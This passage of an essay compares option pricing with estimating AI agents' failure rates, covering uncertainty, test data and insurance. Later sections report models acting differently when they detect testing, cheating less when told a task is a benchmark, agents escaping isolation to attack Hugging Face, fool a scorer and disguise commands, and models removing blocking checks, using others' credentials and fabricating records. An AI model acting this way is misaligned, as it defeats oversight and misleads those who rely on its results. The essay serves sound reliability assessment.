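This is consistent with the result that only the mean of p matters for one trial. The uncertain scale gives the controller two possible failure rates, 0.009% and 0.621%, with a mean of 0.315%. Putting the average scale into the formula gives 0.135%, which would be a mistake to use as the average failure rate. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* describes the general situation for leaks and ruptures, where uncertainty about the parameters of an input distribution makes the probability of a leak a random variable.

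The size of the effect depends on what the assessor holds fixed. In the example, the average standard deviation is 1, but the average variance is 1.04. If the average variance had to be 1, a low scale of 0.8 would be paired with a high scale of about 1.17, and the failure probability would be 0.26%. The effect also requires failures to be rare. With a scale of 1, a threshold of √2 gives a failure rate of 7.9%. If failures are more common than that, a small uncertainty about the scale lowers the failure rate.

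Even when uncertainty about the scale raises the risk of failure on the next use, it can lower the risk over a long period. If the controller faces 100 independent disturbances and the scale stays the same throughout, the chance of at least one failure is 23.6%, compared with 12.6% for a scale known to be 1. Over 1,000 disturbances, the chance is 54%, compared with 74%, because a controller facing the higher scale is almost certain to fail, while one facing the lower scale still has a good chance of avoiding failure. The two probabilities are equal at a little over 500 disturbances.

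Whether AI assessors face this kind of uncertainty depends on how they obtain the failure rate. They face it if they simulate a controller under an assumed distribution of disturbances, or if they predict performance from an estimated distribution of task difficulty. A company that counts its agent's failures on a random sample of real requests does not need to know any scale, so it is uncertain about p directly.

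### An estimated probability of zero

Taleb and Cirillo also argue that uncertainty about a probability can raise the probability itself. They imagine someone who says an event has a probability of exactly zero and, when asked how they know, replies that they estimated it. An estimate has an error, and if that error is 1% and symmetric, Taleb and Cirillo conclude that the probability has a lower bound of 1%.

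They are right that the probability should be above zero, but the figure of 1% does not follow. If the estimate of zero could be wrong by up to 1%, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so 1% is an upper bound. The error also can't be symmetric, because the probability cannot be −1%. In an earlier, more careful version of the argument, Taleb points out that probabilities cannot be negative and concludes only that the true one must be greater than zero.

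The boundary at zero does all the work here. To see this, take an error of one percentage point in either direction, with equal chance, and replace any negative result with zero:

| Estimate | Possible values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% or 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0% or 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 1% | 0% or 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% or 11% | 10% |

Once the estimate is at least as large as the error, the error no longer raises the mean. At the other boundary, 100%, error lowers the mean. If testers estimate that an agent always fails at some task, any error in that estimate means that the agent fails less often.

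The argument is therefore a good reason not to report a failure rate of 0% after 50 clean trials, but not a reason to raise an estimate of 10% that could equally well be too high or too low. This is consistent with Taleb's statement that an estimation error in general adds a bias that may be "positive or negative".

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a stronger argument about very small probabilities, using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. An expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are sound. If the chance of a flaw in any of them is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. This applies to the newly certified aircraft, because nearly all of the bound on its risk came from a 1% doubt about the one-in-a-billion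 claim.

The argument does not require an estimate of exactly zero, so it applies to far more cases than the exchange that Taleb and Cirillo imagine. It works because an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by much more. For larger probabilities, doubt about the argument behind an estimate can raise or lower the overall probability. If an argument gives a failure rate of 30% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the rate would be 5% if it were flawed, the doubt lowers the overall rate to 27.5%. In both examples, the doubt changes the mean failure rate instead of spreading probability around a fixed mean.

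### Best guesses and means

A defender of Taleb and Cirillo can reply that the reported figure is usually not a mean. A developer who says that a system fails "0.1% of the time, give or take a factor of 3" is probably giving a best guess, with multiplicative errors in either direction. If so, the uncertainty does raise the probability of failure above the reported figure, even for one trial.

Suppose the failure rate has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1%, and "a factor of 3" means one standard deviation on the log scale. The mean is then

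$$0.1\% \times e^{(\ln 3)^2/2} \approx 0.18\%.$$

If the failure rate is three times the estimate of 0.1%, it is 0.2 percentage points higher, but if it is a third of the estimate, it is only 0.067 points lower. With a factor of 5, the mean is 0.37%. The phrase "a factor of 3" is ambiguous. If the developer meant that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.033% and 0.3%, the mean is only about 0.12%.

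The gap is larger if the reported figure is the single most likely value, or mode. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a lognormal distribution with a mode of 0.3% and a mean of 1%. Its median is about 0.67%. This matters for certification because the safety standard they discuss sorts systems into bands by failure rate, and 0.3% is in the middle of the band from 0.1% to 1%. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system belongs in that band or a better one, the mean failure rate falls in the next worse band.

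Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a safety function. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The remaining experts were about 90% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, yet the mean was 1%, because their judgements were lopsided, as in the lognormal example. The researchers think their results support a habit among safety assessors of placing a system one band lower than the evidence suggests, to allow for uncertainty.

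So the reply is good for expert judgements and very low failure rates, but weaker for failure rates based on many observed failures. With one failure in 1,000 trials and a uniform prior, the most likely rate is 0.1% and the mean is 0.2%, twice as high. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the most likely rate is 10% and the mean is 10.08%, so it hardly matters which the testers report. Many AI agents still fail often enough for testers to base their failure rates on many observed failures.

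The correction also changes direction for systems that usually fail. If the median failure rate is 90% and its log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean failure rate is about 83%.

The reply justifies converting a best guess into a mean, which an assessor has to do once. If the assessor then widens the distribution without changing that mean, the predicted probability of failure on the next use stays the same. An assessor who receives a figure of 0.1% should therefore ask whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value before adding anything for uncertainty.

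### Which predictions follow the option intuition

In the table below, "option intuition" means the expectation that more uncertainty makes the bad event more likely. The first five rows assume a shared failure rate whose mean stays fixed as its spread changes.

| Quantity predicted | Curvature | Effect of uncertainty | Does the option intuition apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on one trial | None (linear in p) | None | No |
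| Expected number of failures | None (linear in p) | None | No |
| At least one failure in several trials | Concave in p | Lowers the probability | No, the sign is reversed |
| Failure on every one of several trials | Convex in p | Raises the probability | Yes |
| At least r failures in n trials, with r between 1 and n | Convex in p below (r − 1)/(n − 1), concave above | Usually raises the probability of high counts and lowers that of low ones | For high counts |
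| Failure on one trial, with a fixed average scale for a normal disturbance | Convex in the scale if the threshold is more than √2 standard deviations away | Raises the probability of rare failures and lowers that of common ones | For rare failures |
| Failure on one trial, with a fixed median and a lognormal spread | Convex in the logarithm of p | Raises the probability above the median | Yes, if the reported rate is a median |
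| Failure on one trial, with an estimate of exactly zero | None, but p cannot be negative | Raises the probability above zero | The direction is right, but the cause is the boundary |

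## Where the practical assumptions of the comparison fail

The comparison with option pricing can fail in practice even where the option intuition gives the right direction. Option pricers rely on plentiful data, market prices and hedges, and a company that deploys an AI agent usually lacks at least one of these.

### How much data an estimate needs

Suppose a pricer estimates volatility from N daily returns that are independent and normally distributed. The estimated variance then has variance 2σ⁴/N, so its relative error is √(2/N). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so for the volatility it is about

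$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2N}},$$

or 4.5% for the 250 trading days in a year.

When failures are rare, the number of failures f is roughly Poisson, with a standard deviation of about √f. The relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore about 1/√f, or 50% for four failures. To match the pricer's 4.5%, a tester needs about 500 failures, which takes 5,000 trials at a failure rate of 10% and 500,000 at 0.1%. The pricer learns about volatility from every daily return, large or small, while the tester learns very little about a low failure rate from a single pass.

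An estimated volatility of 20% with a relative standard error of 4.5% has a 90% interval of about 18.5% to 21.5%, and averaging over this narrow range changes most option prices very little. The estimate of a failure rate can be much less precise in relative terms. After four failures in 4,000 trials, with a uniform prior, the 90% interval for the rate is 0.05% to 0.23%. The chance of no failures in the next 1,000 uses is then 33% under the mixture and 29% using only the mean failure rate.

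However, the 4.5% figure understates the pricer's error, because real returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The general formula for the relative error is √((κ − 1)/(4N)), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution. With a kurtosis of 10, the error more than doubles to 9.5%. Volatility may also change, so an estimate from last year's returns may be wrong for next year. A tester can run an agent as often as the budget allows, but a pricer has only one history of a share's returns.

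The tester can also choose which trials to run. In the example where nine in ten refund requests are routine and one in ten involves a foreign currency, a random sample of 1,000 requests estimates the overall failure rate with a relative error of 30%. Testing 500 of each kind and weighting the results by each kind's share of traffic reduces the error to 17%. Random sampling would need about 3,150 trials to match that. This method works only if the tester knows in advance which requests are likely to be hard and how common they are.

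### Where the weights come from

Option pricers choose weights that reproduce market prices. If volatility is either 10% or 30%, the one-year call with a strike of 150 is worth almost nothing at 10% and 1.49 at 30%. If the call trades at 1.04, the fitted weight on 30% is 0.7. Investors may still think the two volatilities are equally likely, and pay extra for the call because it gains value in turbulent markets.

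This distinction matters when forecasting volatility, but not when pricing a similar option, because that option's price should include the same charge for risk. Ayache, Henrotte and colleagues point out in *Can anyone solve the smile problem?* that converting pricing probabilities into real ones requires a separate input, the reward investors demand for bearing the share's risk.

Nobody trades contracts on the refund agent's failure rate, so the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are an assessor's beliefs. They include no risk premium, which makes them easier to use as forecasts, but the assessor has no market to check them against. A trader whose weights imply a price of 0.75 for a call that sells at 1.04 can see the disagreement at once, while an assessor may need months of real use to discover a similar mistake.

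An assessor can also build an allowance for risk into the weights without noticing. Raising the bad level's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 "to be safe" raises the mean failure rate from 1.09% to 2.08%. If the company also exaggerates the cost of each failure out of caution, it counts that caution twice. The assessor can avoid this by keeping the weights true to their beliefs and putting the caution into the costs or the approval threshold. If assessors disagree about the weights, repeating the analysis with a set of priors can show whether the disagreement affects the decision.

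An insurer's quote would be an imperfect substitute for the missing market price. It would reflect an outside opinion of the failure rate, but it would also include the insurer's expenses, profit and charge for risk.

### Hedging and insurance

A trader who has sold a call with a strike of 100 loses if volatility turns out to be high, because the call is worth 11.92 at a volatility of 30% and only 3.99 at 10%. A call with a strike of 125 is worth 4.42 and 0.05. By buying about 1.8 of these, the trader gains on one position what the other loses. (The trader still has to buy or sell shares to offset moves in the share price.)

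The company using the refund agent can't buy an asset that rises in value when the agent turns out to be bad. It can buy insurance, but insurance works by pooling losses that are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each make 100 uses of the agent, at $30 per mishandled refund. The expected claims are $32.70 per company. The standard deviation of the average claim depends on what the companies share:

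| Arrangement | Standard deviation of claims per company |
|---|---|
| One company alone | $94 |
| 1,000 companies, each with a different agent and an independent unknown rate | $3 |
| 1,000 companies with the same agent | $89 |

When customers all use the same agent, pooling removes almost none of the risk. If the agent is bad, the insurer faces claims of about $300,000 after collecting perhaps $33,000 in premiums. The insurer could limit how many customers it covers for any one model. A warranty from the model's vendor would protect the customers but concentrate the same loss on the vendor.

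The ability to stop using the agent is a better substitute for a hedge. If the company withdraws it after the second failure, the expected number of failures over the 100 planned uses falls from 1.09 to 0.29. A good agent would be withdrawn only about 0.5% of the time. However, the company has to notice failures quickly and be able to tolerate two of them.

### Markets are incomplete and unstable too

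A defender of the comparison can reply that it is unfair to contrast real AI systems with textbook markets. Ayache and colleagues supply good evidence for this when they note that option prices have been inconsistent with the Black-Scholes model since the market crash of October 1987.

They also show that market prices may not determine the weights. They fitted a 15-parameter model to the same market prices twice, from different starting guesses. Both versions matched the prices fairly closely. But for a 90-day put option with a strike of 103 that becomes worthless if the share touches 95, one version gave a price of 0.99 and the other 1.29.

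The best hedge also differed between the versions. For a call with a strike of 107, the prices were nearly identical, 1.013 and 1.019, but the best hedge was 0.22 of a share in one version and 0.15 in the other. Even the best hedge with shares and cash left a hedging error with a standard deviation of 1.44 or 1.26, more than the price of the option.

An option trader may also have ambiguous weights and a poor hedge, so these differences from the AI case are partly a matter of degree. But the trader has more ways to improve the position. Ayache and colleagues found that when they added the prices of simple barrier contracts, the model reached a solution equivalent to the first version, even when the search started from the second. An AI assessor can run more tests but has no traded prices to add.

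### Changing conditions

Option models can let volatility change over time, and reliability models can allow for some changes in an AI system's use, tools and version.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* handles changes in use by estimating a separate failure rate for each type of task and weighting each rate by how often that type comes up. If the mix changes, the assessor changes the weights without repeating the tests. Reweighting matters most for models whose performance varies widely between task types. On the two reading-comprehension sets where GPT-4o's failure rate could move from 13% to 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored about 90% and 84%. Reversing a nine-to-one mix would raise its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

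Rabanser and colleagues extend the idea to operating conditions. They run the same tasks normally, then with tool failures, altered data formats or reworded prompts, and compare the success rates. Each extra condition needs its own trials. If the refund agent's 50 clean trials were split evenly across five conditions, separate uniform priors would give each condition a mean failure rate of 8.3%, compared with 1.9% for the pooled trials. Pooling some information across conditions reduces this problem, but the assessor then has to defend the assumption that the conditions resemble each other.

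The mix itself may also be uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues give a range for the expected share of a category when m of M logged requests belong to it:

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2 and two foreign-currency requests in a log of 20, the expected share is between 9% and 18%, and the refund agent's mean failure rate between 1.0% and 1.9%. The range narrows as the log grows, but a log describes past users and cannot rule out a different mix next year.

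Model updates can change the failure rate, so the analysis should let the rate vary over time. Suppose the refund agent currently fails 0.1% of the time, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that raises this to 10%. Immediately after an update, the mean failure rate is about 0.3%, no matter how long earlier versions ran without failing. If the new version then completes 50 trials without failing, the mean falls to about 0.101%. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore suggest repeating an assessment whenever the model version, prompt or usage mix changes, and using the result to decide whether to release the new version.

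If a provider changes the model without notice, the assessor can give older results less weight. If the assessor runs 1,000 trials a week and their weight falls by 10% each week, the record never counts for more than 10,000 trials. This keeps a long record from making the assessor overconfident, but the right rate depends on how often the system changes, which the assessor may not know.

None of these methods is enough when people deliberately look for inputs that fail. Customers might discover that foreign-currency requests produce overpayments. If half of all requests then involve foreign currency, the refund agent's failure rate rises from 1.09% to 5.05%, and if all of them do, it rises to 10%. The assessor should plan for the worst condition an attacker can reach, because an average over ordinary traffic no longer applies. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their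 measurements, so a good score on those measurements is not evidence that a system resists attack.

Markets have a version of this problem too. Ayache and colleagues warn that a trader with a wrong model of future volatility can lose to someone who picks a contract that exploits the error.

### Tests that change behaviour

A language model's failure rate can change when the model recognises a test (an ability known as *evaluation awareness*), whereas a share's volatility does not depend on whether a pricer is recording its daily returns.

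*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and in each closed-source family the newest model scored highest. The study didn't measure whether models think about being tested unprompted. But Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of Apollo's test runs for scheming. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

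Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to check for this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. This does not prove that the difference in activations affects behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

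Other experiments changed what the model was told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task with an unusually blunt hint. In a different experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that a note about testing also reduced a measured bias in almost all the models.

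The error can also go the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

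This may be because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

The mixture must therefore treat the failure rate in tests and the failure rate in use as separate unknowns. Suppose unlimited testing shows a failure rate of exactly 1%, but the log-odds in real use may differ from the test value by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5. As in the earlier log-odds example, the mean failure rate in use is then 2.6%, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce the uncertainty. For comparison, Fable 5.2's cheating rate changed by 1.9 on the log-odds scale. The mean is set to zero because the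 evidence conflicts. A correction that always raised the failure rate found in tests would have been wrong for all six OpenAI models.

More realistic tests help, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that models can detect inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations. Scoring a random sample of real uses avoids the gap between testing and use altogether. But failures in that sample have real consequences, so a company would want to start with closely supervised or easily reversible tasks.

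### Agents that communicate

Agents that influence each other can fail together even when the failure rate is known. When any two trials have correlation ρ and a known failure rate p, the variance of the number of failures is

$$np(1-p) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p).$$

This has the same form as the variance under an unknown shared rate, with ρp(1 − p) in place of v. An assessor cannot tell from the spread in one batch of results whether it comes from an unknown rate or from correlation between outcomes. The difference matters because testing can eventually reveal an unknown rate, but the correlation would remain even if the assessor knew p exactly.

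Communication between agents can also raise the average failure rate. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a forbidden shortcut on its own. If the agents are isolated, one of them uses it on average. If they share discoveries and all copy the first one, the chance that every agent uses it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the expected number rises to about 632. Testing agents individually would not reveal this increase.

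Real agents have spread such behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July cyber-security evaluation in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring system. Counting those 700 agents as independent failures would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence about any single agent's failure rate.

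The incident also weakens the assumption that testers can score trials correctly. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material, and it describes these readers as often unreliable.

The fraction for shared causes that Tunctürk and colleagues use cannot represent this kind of spread, because it only divides up the failure probability that the agents already have, and communication can add to that probability. A better fix is to treat the whole group of agents as the system and each complete run of the group as one trial. This leaves much less data, since 50 clean runs of a group of 1,000 agents count as 50 trials rather than 50,000.

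### Failures outside the list

An option contract defines its payoff exactly, whatever moves the share price. The HIP-LLM paper notes that language models have no comparable specification, so what counts as a failure can be subjective and the scoring can be noisy.

Suppose the refund agent pays every customer the right amount but sometimes reveals another customer's address. If the test checks only the amount, those trials count as passes. Beta distributions and sets of priors do not help, because here they describe only the rate of wrong payments, and no reweighting of those rates gives the rate of privacy breaches.

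РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) makes the same point about fixed safety tests, which cover only known risks and selected environments. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for unknown problems. According to Infobae, these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such audits can identify new failures, but their results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the failures occur in real use.

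An assessor can reserve some probability for failures that the tests do not cover. If there is a 1% chance of an undetected problem that affects 10% of uses, the refund agent's mean failure rate after 50 clean trials rises from 0.106% to about 0.205%. More trials of the same kind should not reduce this reserve, because they could not detect the problem. The 1% and 10% are guesses, but leaving out the reserve amounts to assuming that no such problem exists. If an audit later finds a specific problem, the testers can write trials for it and replace that part of the reserve with a measured rate.
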